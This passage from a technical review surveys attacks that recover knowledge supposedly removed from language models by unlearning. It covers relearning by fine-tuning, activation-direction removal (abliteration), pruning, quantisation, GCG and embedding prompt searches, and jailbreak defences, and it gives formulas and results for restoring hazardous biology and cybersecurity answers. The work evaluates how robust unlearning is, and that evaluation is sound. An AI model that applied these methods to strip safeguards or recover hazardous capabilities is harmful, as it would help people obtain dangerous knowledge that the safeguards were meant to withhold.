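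Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text may fail to restore the unlearned knowledge because Wikipedia was the retain set when these models were unlearned, though neither study tested this explanation. Unlearning had already kept the model's activations on such text close to the original ones, so fine-tuning on more of it gives the model little to correct. In the equation at the start of this section, the gradient for $x$ would have almost no component that removes the obstruction. General biology text was not in the retain set, and unlearning probably distorted the activations on it too. An experiment could check this by using a different retain set during unlearning and then attacking with Wikipedia text.

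Another result from Dang and colleagues fits the same explanation. They had trained a model to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. In the variant that adds a random vector, unlearning reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five biology texts from the forget set raised it to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1%, recovering 84% of the lost accuracy. Cybersecurity texts cannot teach a model biology, and they have little in common with biology papers in subject or style, but they share the distortion because the same training run displaced the activations on both. This is strong evidence against the objection that relearning attacks teach the model the answers.

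The effect was much weaker when the added vector stood for a concept. With the truthfulness vector, fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 29.7% to 34.3%. Fine-tuning on five biology texts lowered it to 25.3% and cut the MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so that run damaged the model instead of restoring it. Dang and colleagues raised the same model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 62.8%, almost the original level, by deleting a direction from its activations without changing its weights. Someone who had tried only these fine-tuning runs might therefore have wrongly concluded that the biology knowledge was gone.

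## Changes to weights and activations that need no training

After fine-tuning failed to restore their truthfulness-vector model's biology knowledge, Dang and colleagues recovered almost all of it without training by deleting a direction from the model's activations. This kind of recovery is better evidence of hidden knowledge than recovery through fine-tuning, because no new text could have taught the model the answers.

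A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since the attacker may have changed the wrong weights or activations. The score an attack recovers is therefore a lower bound on the knowledge left in the model.

### Deleting a direction from the activations

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. Łucki and colleagues looked for a similar direction in unlearned models. They ran questions based on the forget set through the original model and the unlearned one, and recorded the activations after every layer. The direction at each layer is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

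$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unlearned}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{original}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unlearned}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

While the unlearned model is answering a question, the attacker replaces each activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

The dot product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along $\mathbf{r}$. Subtracting $(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$ from $\mathbf{h}$ removes the component along $\mathbf{r}$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged.

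Suppose activations had only two numbers, and unlearning had shifted every hazardous question by (6, 8). The shift has length 10, so $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A question whose original activation was (2, 1) becomes (8, 9). Its component along $\mathbf{r}$ is 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 12, and subtracting 12$\mathbf{r}$ = (7.2, 9.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Another question, originally (1, 3), becomes (7, 11) after the shift and (−0.8, 0.6) after the same procedure. The procedure removes the shift, but the activations of the two questions still differ.

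The attack doesn't restore the original activations exactly. The vector (2, 1) had a component of 2 along $\mathbf{r}$ before unlearning, and the attack deletes that too. This is a serious loss for a vector with two dimensions, but Zephyr-7B's activation vectors have 4,096, and the attack removes only one of them.

For RMU, that dimension probably carried little information to begin with, because its direction should lie close to the random vector that RMU pushes activations towards. Dang and colleagues prove that a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions is very likely to be almost at right angles to any given concept vector. The chance that their dot product exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2\exp(-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2)$, which for $d$ = 4,096 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1 is under three in a billion. They also tested deletion as an unlearning method by training Zephyr-7B to remove the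 component along a chosen vector from its activations on forget-set text. With a random vector, accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%, but with a truthfulness vector it fell to 32.9%.

An attacker who doesn't want to intervene every time the model runs can make the change once, in the weights. If a layer computes $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, then

$$\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r} = W\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}W\mathbf{x} = (W - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}W)\,\mathbf{x}$$

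so replacing $W$ with $W - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}W$ produces a matrix that can't write anything along $\mathbf{r}$. The attacker has to edit every matrix that adds to the activations. The match is exact only if they delete the same $\mathbf{r}$ at every layer, because each layer also passes its input on unchanged. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run. Papers call direction removal orthogonalisation or abliteration.

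### How much comes back

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio in Łucki and colleagues' experiments, where the original model scored 64.4%. The recovered shares, in brackets, are calculated from the paper's accuracies. Pruning and the logit lens are explained below.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction removal | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
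| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

Direction removal undid RMU completely and left the model's MMLU score at about 57%. It restored about 440 correct answers. The attacker applies the same fixed vectors to every question, so the vectors cannot supply the right letter for each one. Łucki and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt by Arditi and Chughtai, who removed a single direction across all layers and reached 54.2%, recovering 70% of the lost accuracy. Letting the direction vary by layer recovered the rest.

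The result also shows that RMU scrambles activations less than its idealised description implies. When Łucki and colleagues deleted the direction $\mathbf{u}$ at the target layer alone, accuracy rose to 56.7%, recovering 78% of what RMU had removed. If hazardous tokens reached that layer as $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus noise, the deletion would have left only noise. Most of the information the upper layers needed to answer the question was therefore still present, with a large constant offset added to it. Deleting the direction at all three layers that RMU had changed recovered the lost accuracy in full.

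NPO and DPO held up better. Their suppression is spread through the network, and deleting the direction at any single layer brought accuracy to 38% at most. Deleting it at every layer recovered more but did some damage, lowering the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. On the cybersecurity questions, the same attack broke the NPO model altogether and reduced its MMLU score to chance. Partial recovery doesn't show that NPO erased anything, because the refusal-trained DPO model also recovered only partly. (The paper's appendix gives DPO 56.1% for what appears to be the same attack.)

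The 64.7% result depends on having the original model or an equivalent, because the direction is a difference between two models. Łucki and colleagues assume that the attacker has either the original or an equivalent made by fine-tuning the unlearning away. In both cases the attacker already has a model that can answer the questions, and so hardly needs the attack. The result is therefore most useful as a measurement of what RMU left in the weights.

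A version of the attack that uses only the unlearned model is a better guide to the practical threat. It takes the difference between the model's activations on hazardous questions and on harmless text. With general MMLU questions as the harmless text, the RMU model reached 54.6%, a recovered share of 72%, while its MMLU score fell by about three points. The NPO model reached 49.4% with Wikipedia text, which is higher than when the attacker had the original model. Releasing only the unlearned model therefore weakens direction removal against RMU but doesn't prevent it.

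The attack doesn't work on every model. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, repeated it on models trained to stop producing toxic text, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automated classifier. On GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, RMU had lowered the toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.363, and direction removal raised it to 0.525. On Gemma-2B, direction removal moved the score by no more than 0.004 for any of the five methods compared. Some of those methods had changed Gemma very little, which left little to recover, but RMU had lowered its score from 0.486 to 0.356. When the researchers fine-tuned the same RMU model on ten toxic examples, its score rose to 0.579. Fine-tuning could have taught the model toxicity afresh, because toxicity is a habit of speech rather than a body of facts. Even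 so, the failure of direction removal is not enough to conclude that RMU erased anything from Gemma.

### Setting a small set of weights to zero

Pruning a model means setting chosen weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues used a method called set-difference pruning. They scored each weight's importance to the model separately on the forget set and on MMLU, then zeroed the weights that were important for the forget set but not for MMLU.

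Zeroing those weights raised the unlearned models' WMDP-Bio scores by more than ten points every time, while MMLU scores changed by about two points at most. In an ordinary model, those weights would presumably store hazardous knowledge, and zeroing them should lower the WMDP-Bio score. Because it rose instead, many of the weights must have been suppressing that knowledge. The zeroed weights made up 0.9% of all weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.

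Pruning recovered less than direction removal did, especially from RMU, probably because each weight in an unlearned model is the sum of its original value and the unlearning edit, and setting it to zero removes both. Pruning is also slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. In a model with seven billion weights, 0.9% is more than 60 million, and choosing that many by their scores on the forget set gives the attacker far more freedom than choosing one vector per layer. It still seems very unlikely that the choice could encode hundreds of answers, since the scores only measure importance.

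### Reading the answer from intermediate layers

The logit lens reads a model's intermediate activations without changing the model. It applies the final matrix, which normally turns the last layer's activations into word scores, to the activations of an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. Łucki and colleagues used it to read the scores for A, B, C and D at each layer. If the model computes the right answer and then suppresses it, that answer should show up in the scores at an intermediate layer.

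In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers become readable at layer 19 of 32. In the RMU version, accuracy stays near chance at every layer and peaks at 31.8%. Li and colleagues also found almost nothing when they used linear probes on the activations of their unlearned models.

The same RMU model scores 64.7% once someone deletes a direction from its activations, so the logit lens result doesn't show that the knowledge was erased. The logit lens can only find an answer that the model has computed, and RMU garbles the question in the early layers, long before answers normally form. Reading activations therefore can't show what the unchanged upper layers would do with a clean input. Łucki and colleagues say that unlearning removes knowledge from the activations more effectively than refusal training does. Their figures support this, but the knowledge could still be in the weights.

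The logit lens gives some indication of where the suppression happens. It recovered 48.2% from the DPO model (the paper's text gives 56%), so refusal training seems to let the model compute many of the answers and override them in later layers. Used alone, the lens would mislead an evaluator comparing how well the two unlearning methods withstand tampering. RMU resisted the lens better than NPO did, but direction removal, pruning and brief fine-tuning undid RMU more easily.

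### Rounding that undoes unlearning by accident

People who run language models on limited hardware often quantise them first, storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. They may have no interest in hazardous knowledge and may not know that the developer applied unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) counts quantisation among the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no carefully designed prompts and no further training on the forget set.

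In its simplest form, quantisation to $N$ bits rounds each weight in a block to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\Big(\frac{w}{\Delta}\Big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits, the step between quantized values is 200/8 = 25, so every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes 0. At 8 bits, the step is 200/128, or about 1.56.

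If unlearning changes a weight by 1, and the weight started at a random point between two rounding boundaries, the chance that it crosses one is 1/25, or 4%, at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the original and unlearned weights will therefore usually round to the same value, which erases the edit. The few weights that do cross a boundary move by a whole step, so some of the unlearning survives in a sparse, coarse form. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures this effect as the share of edited weights that land on a different 4-bit value after unlearning.

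Developers keep unlearning edits small, using low learning rates and a retain term, because large edits damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the peak learning rate in MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, is one-thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used to pretrain Llama-3-8B.

They tested the idea on the two halves of MUSE, which are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, starting each time from a model fine-tuned on the texts. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with one of two retain terms. One retain term continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalises any drift from the original model's predictions on that set. They then quantised the resulting models. The table shows how much each model's continuations of passages from the novels overlapped with the real text, scored out of 100.

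| Model | Before quantisation | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model is the comparison that was missing from the experiments on hazardous biology. Rounding didn't make it recite Harry Potter, so the passages that the unlearned models recited must have come from what unlearning left behind. Rounding to the nearest step also uses no data whatsoever. The only input is the unlearned model's own weights. (Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which do consult some general text to choose the rounding, gave almost the same results on the news articles.)

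Across both datasets, models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as expected from the step sizes. Models unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero on the targeted knowledge at 4 bits, but they had also lost everything else they knew about the subject.

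*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with lower figures. Word-for-word recall of the news articles was 13% of the original model's before quantisation and 54% after. Both percentages are relative to the original at full precision, but quantisation reduces the original's recall too. Relative to the original at 4 bits, the 54% would be about 92%.

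They also offer a different explanation. If rounding changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}$ becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(W + \Delta W) \approx \mathcal{L}(W) + g^{\top}\Delta W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W^{\top} H\,\Delta W$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature at the unlearned weights. When Wang and colleagues plotted the loss around an unlearned model, the part for forgetting sat in a narrow, steep basin and the part for retained knowledge in a much flatter one. The same rounding error can therefore undo the forgetting and leave general ability mostly intact. This is the sharp-minimum explanation for fast relearning again, with rounding in place of fine-tuning.

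Both explanations could be true, but they predict different effects from random noise of the same size as the rounding error. If steep curvature alone explains the recovery, this noise should also bring the knowledge back. It should restore much less of the knowledge if the edits vanish because old and new weights round to the same value.

Fixes for the problem tend to remove knowledge the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. On the Harry Potter text, this cut the 4-bit score of NPO with the drift penalty from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score for related knowledge that the model should have kept also fell, from 50.4 to 34.9. Wang and colleagues simulated the rounding during unlearning and trained only selected layers. With the same version of NPO on the news articles, their 4-bit model answered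 questions about the forgotten articles slightly worse than a retrained model, but it scored 31.6 on the articles it was supposed to remember, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports a much worse trade-off for unlearning through LoRA adapters on a model already stored in 4 bits. After unlearning with gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters raised accuracy on the unlearned facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. Khan and Sohel's own method kept this accuracy below 5%, but accuracy on the retained facts fell from 52.1% to 4.5%. They found no such recovery of unlearned facts when they merged the adapters into the model and then quantised the whole model with a format whose steps are unevenly spaced, so the effect of rounding depends on which numbers are rounded and how.

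Some newer unlearning methods withstand quantisation better. The one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* mostly kept its effect at 4 bits on both halves of MUSE. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning of hazardous knowledge on WMDP survives rounding to 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability. In both cases, the developers tested their own methods. *KUDA* also tested a different kind of knowledge from that in the worst quantisation failures so far, which involve news articles and novels that the models had learned in fine-tuning. Hazardous biology learned in pretraining may not come back as easily.

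## Optimised prompts and embeddings

An attacker can also leave an unlearned model unchanged and use a program to search for an input that elicits the unlearned knowledge. The search normally requires the weights, but in the most common version it produces a text string that anyone can paste into a chat window, including people who could not fine-tune a model or edit its activations.

### How a program searches for a prompt

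The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou, later the lead author of the circuit-breaker paper, introduced with colleagues in 2023. The attacker chooses a question $q$ and a target $y$, typically the opening words of a reply that complies. They attach a string of filler tokens $x$ to the question, and the program keeps changing the string to make the target more probable. The quantity to minimise is

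$$J(x) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A refusal-trained model that has started on a compliant reply tends to continue it, so the opening words are often enough.

Text is awkward to optimise because a word can't change by a small amount. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single-token replacements, and running the model on each of them would take far too long. GCG uses gradients to decide which ones are worth trying. It treats the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_i$ with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic also works for values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a gradient with respect to $e_i$. To a first approximation, replacing token $v$ with token $w$ changes the loss by

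$$\Delta J \approx \big[\nabla_{e_i}J\big]_w - \big[\nabla_{e_i}J\big]_v$$

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 640,000 replacements. As Dang and colleagues describe in their 2024 analysis of RMU, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative gradients at each position. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted changes, keeps the one that lowers the real loss most, and repeats the process. It needs to run the model because the estimate assumes a much smaller change than replacing a token. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best change available at each step without looking ahead.

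### Vectors in place of words

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called its embedding. In an embedding attack, the attacker skips this step, feeds vectors directly into the model and adjusts them by gradient descent. This is much easier than choosing words because the vectors can change by any amount. The resulting vectors usually don't match any real words, so the attacker can't type them into a chat window and has to be running the model.

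Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, which means that an embedding attack has all the options of a text attack and many more. Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $k$ for the number of tokens, $d$ for the length of an embedding and $E$ for the lookup table. Then

$$\min_{z \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times d}} J(z) \;\le\; \min_{x \in V^k} J(E(x))$$

If the best possible embedding attack can't produce the target, no text of the same length in the same place can, which is why evaluators like embedding attacks. In practice, the search can get stuck well short of the best attack, so a failed embedding attack does not guarantee that text attacks will fail too.

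In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used embedding attacks against unlearned open-weight models and reported extracting supposedly deleted information.

The attacker can also perturb the activations at a middle layer, again using gradients to find the most effective change. Latent adversarial training exposes a model to such perturbations as a defence. Some activation attacks need no search. One is activation steering, which Seyitoğlu and colleagues applied to unlearned models in 2024. The attacker takes a question, for example about Harry Potter, and makes copies with invented names in place of the real ones. The attacker then subtracts the average activations for the copies from the activations for the real question. The difference represents what the real names contribute. The attacker adds it to the model's activations while the model is generating its reply,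 then checks whether words from the correct answer appear more often than they do without it.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, ran this attack against five unlearning methods on three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. Only gradient ascent consistently held the attack near chance on all three models. However, they applied gradient ascent without a retain term, which can severely damage a model's general ability, and this damage may partly explain the result. A positive result from steering is fairly good evidence of hidden knowledge, because the attacker computes the added vector from the question without using the answer.

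### Why GCG seemed to fail against RMU

Li and colleagues' prompt search got only gibberish from their unlearned Yi-34B. Łucki and colleagues modified prompts by hand to attack RMU. They paraphrased questions, translated them into less common languages and added examples of compliance, but none of these changes helped much either.

Dang and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the failure of GCG. It starts from the idealised picture of RMU, in which every hazardous token reaches the target layer as the fixed vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a little noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Call the activations at that layer $\mathbf{h}$. By the chain rule, the gradient that GCG uses to rank replacements is

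$$\nabla_{e_i} J = \Big(\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}}{\partial e_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} J, \qquad \mathbf{h} \approx c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ is the same whatever the prompt contains, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. GCG then ranks its 640,000 replacements almost entirely by noise. In their 2026 paper on misdirection, Dang and colleagues still describe a random target vector as flooding the activations with noise.

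They presented the argument as an account of RMU's robustness. They supported it with the search by Li and colleagues and ran no new attack for the main analysis. A less favourable possible explanation is what researchers who study adversarial inputs call gradient masking, in which a defence hides the signal that a search follows without removing what the attacker wants. Łucki and colleagues warn that unlearning methods based on noise can look misleadingly good in tests with GCG.

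They also found a problem that better gradients would not fix. When they gave the RMU model a question and the beginning of a correct reply, trying beginnings of various lengths, it still produced nonsense. GCG is usually used to make a model begin a compliant reply, so an attack on RMU could fully achieve this without the attacker learning anything.

The attack is also weaker because GCG normally puts the string after the question. A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the string cannot alter the question's activations, which RMU has already distorted.

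A measurement by Łucki and colleagues gives some idea of how close a real RMU model is to the idealised picture. In one example question, they compared the activations of different tokens at the last layer that RMU had modified. From the first hazardous token onwards, the cosine similarity between tokens was above 0.8, a pattern absent from the original model. If each token's activations are a shared vector plus an individual part of about the same size for every token, a cosine of 0.8 leaves roughly a fifth of the squared length to the individual part. That is a lot of noise to search through, but the tokens are still distinguishable, as the success of direction removal suggests.

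### A search adapted to the defence

Łucki and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the particular defence it faces. They started from an improved relative of GCG and moved the string in front of the question, where it can affect the activations of everything that follows. They also changed what the search aims for. Besides the probability of a target reply, it measures how far the unlearned model's activations lie from those of the original Zephyr-7B when both read the same text:

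$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{|L|\,n}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\lVert \mathbf{h}^{\,l}_{\text{unlearned}}(t) - \mathbf{h}^{\,l}_{\text{original}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers they compare and $n$ is the number of tokens. The loss is zero when the unlearned model processes the text just as the original did. For RMU, they compared the models at the layers that unlearning had modified and included the question in the comparison. They also gave more weight to early tokens, since a distortion that starts early spreads to all later tokens.

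They optimised the string on six WMDP-Bio questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They then put the same string in front of every question in the benchmark, which is called a universal attack. The table gives accuracy with the questions as plain text and with the formatting markers that a chat model expects. The original model scored 64.4% on plain text and 63.5% in the chat format. The recovered shares are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

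| Version of Zephyr-7B | Plain text: before | After | Recovered share | Chat format: before | After | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% | 31.7% | 51.4% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% | 32.5% | 49.4% | 55% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% | 30.0% | 47.8% | 53% |

For RMU on plain text, the calculation is (53.9 − 29.9)/(64.4 − 29.9), or 24.0/34.5. With one fixed string in front of each question, the model answered about 305 more questions correctly. No string could have done this if the question's tokens reached the target layer as the same vector whatever preceded them. The noise had made the standard search fail, but the model could still use the knowledge.

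RMU was supposed to remove the knowledge that a successful jailbreak could recover, yet the attacks restored more of the lost accuracy with RMU than with refusal training in both the plain-text and chat formats. This comparison is slightly unfair to RMU, because the attack on it had extra tailoring. NPO was the most resistant on plain text but slightly less resistant than DPO in the chat format, so the ranking of those two is uncertain.

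The search recovered about as much from RMU as pruning had, and less than direction removal or fine-tuning. It did comparatively well against NPO, where its 46.0% was slightly above the 45.1% from direction removal and close to the 47.4% from fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, both of which required changes inside the model. On the cybersecurity questions, the search recovered 51% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 43% for NPO and 35% for DPO, but these shares are less reliable because unlearning had lowered accuracy by fewer points there.

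As with direction removal, the attackers used the original model to guide the attack, so they already had a model that could answer the questions. The string is most useful to an attacker who prepares it on one copy, then uses it or passes it on where no model that can answer them is available.

### Revealing an answer or forcing one

An optimised input can make a model produce an answer it never knew. Suppose someone invents a novelist today and gives her first novel an unusual title. No existing model knows that title, but an attacker who searches long enough for an input that produces it may still find one, because the search can encode the title in the input. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds up to about 300 bits, which is plenty for a short phrase. The problem is more serious for embedding attacks, because twenty embeddings of 4,096 numbers each give the attacker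 81,920 numbers to adjust.

If a search is optimised to produce the correct answer, its success provides little evidence that the model knows that answer. One useful control would be to aim the same search at a wrong answer. If wrong answers are as easy to produce as right ones, the attack is forcing the output. Another control would be to run the search on a model that was never trained on the material.

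Universal attacks can be tested on questions that weren't used in the search, which addresses the objection. The string that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9% came from a search over six questions, less than 0.5% of the benchmark. The search didn't use the correct letters for the other 1,267, and a fixed string can't specify A for one question and C for the next. A string that only pushed the model towards one letter would score about 25%.

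Selection may have made the figure slightly too high. Łucki and colleagues produced at least 24 strings for RMU, with different scores, and may have picked the best one by its accuracy on the benchmark. With a sampling error of around 1.4 points, this could account for a few of the 24 points.

They also tried a different kind of search, which uses no target reply. Inserting stray characters into the questions at regular intervals barely changed the RMU model's accuracy. When they instead altered the spelling only where the activations showed the distortion setting in, its accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr-7B's on the same altered questions. The gap may be small partly because the alterations made the questions harder for the original model. But the search uses only the distortion, not which option is correct, so it is hard to see how it could force the right one.

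Multiple-choice accuracy may also not reflect the quality of the replies a user would see. Łucki and colleagues could relatively easily find a string that made the RMU model reply coherently and plausibly, but the replies were often wrong and overconfident. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model (here the original Zephyr-7B) predicts a text. The strings that gave the most coherent replies varied widely in accuracy, and in the chat format the most accurate strings did not give the most coherent replies. A study that counts a jailbreak as successful when the reply contains certain keywords, or when another language model rates it satisfactory, could therefore overstate how much knowledge came back, or miss knowledge that the model still has but can't express in readable sentences.

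### A 2026 test on five questions

Peleg and colleagues wanted to detect suppressed knowledge without attacking the model. As in activation steering, they record how a model's activations change when invented names replace the real ones in a question, then compare these changes across many questions on one subject. The changes should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Across ten chat models, the measure separated questions about Harry Potter, of which the models have knowledge, from questions about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, of whom they can have none.

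To test whether the measure also predicts recovery after unlearning, the study unlearned three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare) and attacked the resulting models in four ways, including GCG. On Llama-3-8B, GCG had no success against any of the unlearning methods.

GCG's failures on Llama-3-8B do not show that the model had forgotten these subjects. To save computing time, Peleg and colleagues ran GCG on only five question-and-answer pairs per model, choosing those with the shortest answers because they are the easiest targets. With five questions, the success rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. The search also aimed at the opening of the correct answer itself, so its successes on the other models are open to the objection about forced answers. The failures on Llama-3-8B are hardly more informative, because they reflect the search more than what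 the model knows. Any model that can still repeat a phrase on request will print a given answer if the prompt spells it out, so strings that produce the target almost certainly exist, and the search did not find them.

The small test also weakens the evidence for a link between GCG and the geometry. In the main analysis, the new scatter measures that best predicted recovery through worked examples in the prompt did not significantly predict GCG's success, although simpler measures of the raw activations did. One scatter measure at layer 29 correlated strongly with GCG's success (−0.85), but over only 11 runs, and the researchers found it by searching every layer and many measures. The correlation remained significant after one correction for this search but narrowly missed significance after a stricter one. Models with more scattered activations tended to be harder to attack with worked examples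 but, on the simpler measures, easier to attack with GCG. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a search can exploit a more dispersed representation because it offers more directions to try, but they say they have not tested this.

They did not fine-tune their unlearned models, so their study doesn't show whether GCG is still weaker than changing the weights. Older studies compared input attacks with weight changes directly. On RMU, Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% with an optimised string and 62.4% by fine-tuning on five examples. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack beat their best input attack on every unlearning method they tried.

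### What limits these attacks in practice

An attacker who can compute gradients already has the weights, and can usually do better by fine-tuning the model than by searching for an adversarial string. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and the resulting model needs no special input. Searching for a string makes more sense for an attacker who wants to use it on a model that someone else hosts.

The search also takes a lot of compute. Each step of GCG takes a backward pass and then a separate run of the model for every replacement it tries, and a full search takes many steps. Peleg and colleagues said they tested so few questions because of the compute required. A universal string takes only one search, after which anyone who has the string can use it on any later question.

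GCG's strings usually look like random fragments of words and punctuation. They have very high perplexity, so a provider could block the prompts with the highest perplexity, though this might also block some code or unusual languages. Attackers can respond by adding a penalty for unnatural text to the loss. Thompson and Sklar's 2024 attack, which Łucki and colleagues adapted, includes such a penalty, computed with several smaller language models. Łucki and colleagues removed it because they wanted to find out what the model knew, not get past a filter. Their 53.9% therefore comes from a search without this penalty, and a string that also had to read naturally might recover less.

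It is most uncertain whether a string found on one model will work on another. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that its strings also worked on other companies' closed models, but those models relied on refusal training. An unlearned model's weak points may depend more on the details of how its developer trained it. Łucki and colleagues' strings were fragile even within a single model. One string that raised accuracy to 51.4% in the chat format reached only 31.2% on plain text, and several worked in one format but not the other. A hosted service adds formatting and instructions that the attacker can't see.

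The altered spellings transferred better to other models. Łucki and colleagues produced them by examining the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and the same altered questions also drew more knowledge out of the NPO and DPO versions. They raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a considerably larger model, by up to 29%. The two RMU models shared an unlearning method, and the attackers could use the smaller one's weights to prepare the attack. Against a closed model, they would have to guess which method the provider had used and build a stand-in themselves.

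## Why defences built around prompts do not cover these attacks

Some developers use unlearning to stop jailbreaks by suppressing harmful replies. A harmful request can be worded in endless ways, but the replies that would satisfy it tend to resemble one another, so suppressing the replies may be easier than anticipating the requests. Tests of the three defences described next covered many kinds of prompt, but none covered attacks that change the model's weights.

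### Unlearning harmful replies

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for jailbreaks, into equal halves for training and testing. They paired each training request with a harmful reply for the model to unlearn and a refusal for it to learn instead. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, but no jailbreak prompts.

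The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded for the held-out requests. "Refusals only" means ordinary training on the refusals, and Safe Unlearning combines NPO with training on refusals and ordinary conversations. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The attack in the last column forces the model's reply to begin with a compliant phrase.

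| Training | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| Refusals only | 17% | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 88% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% |

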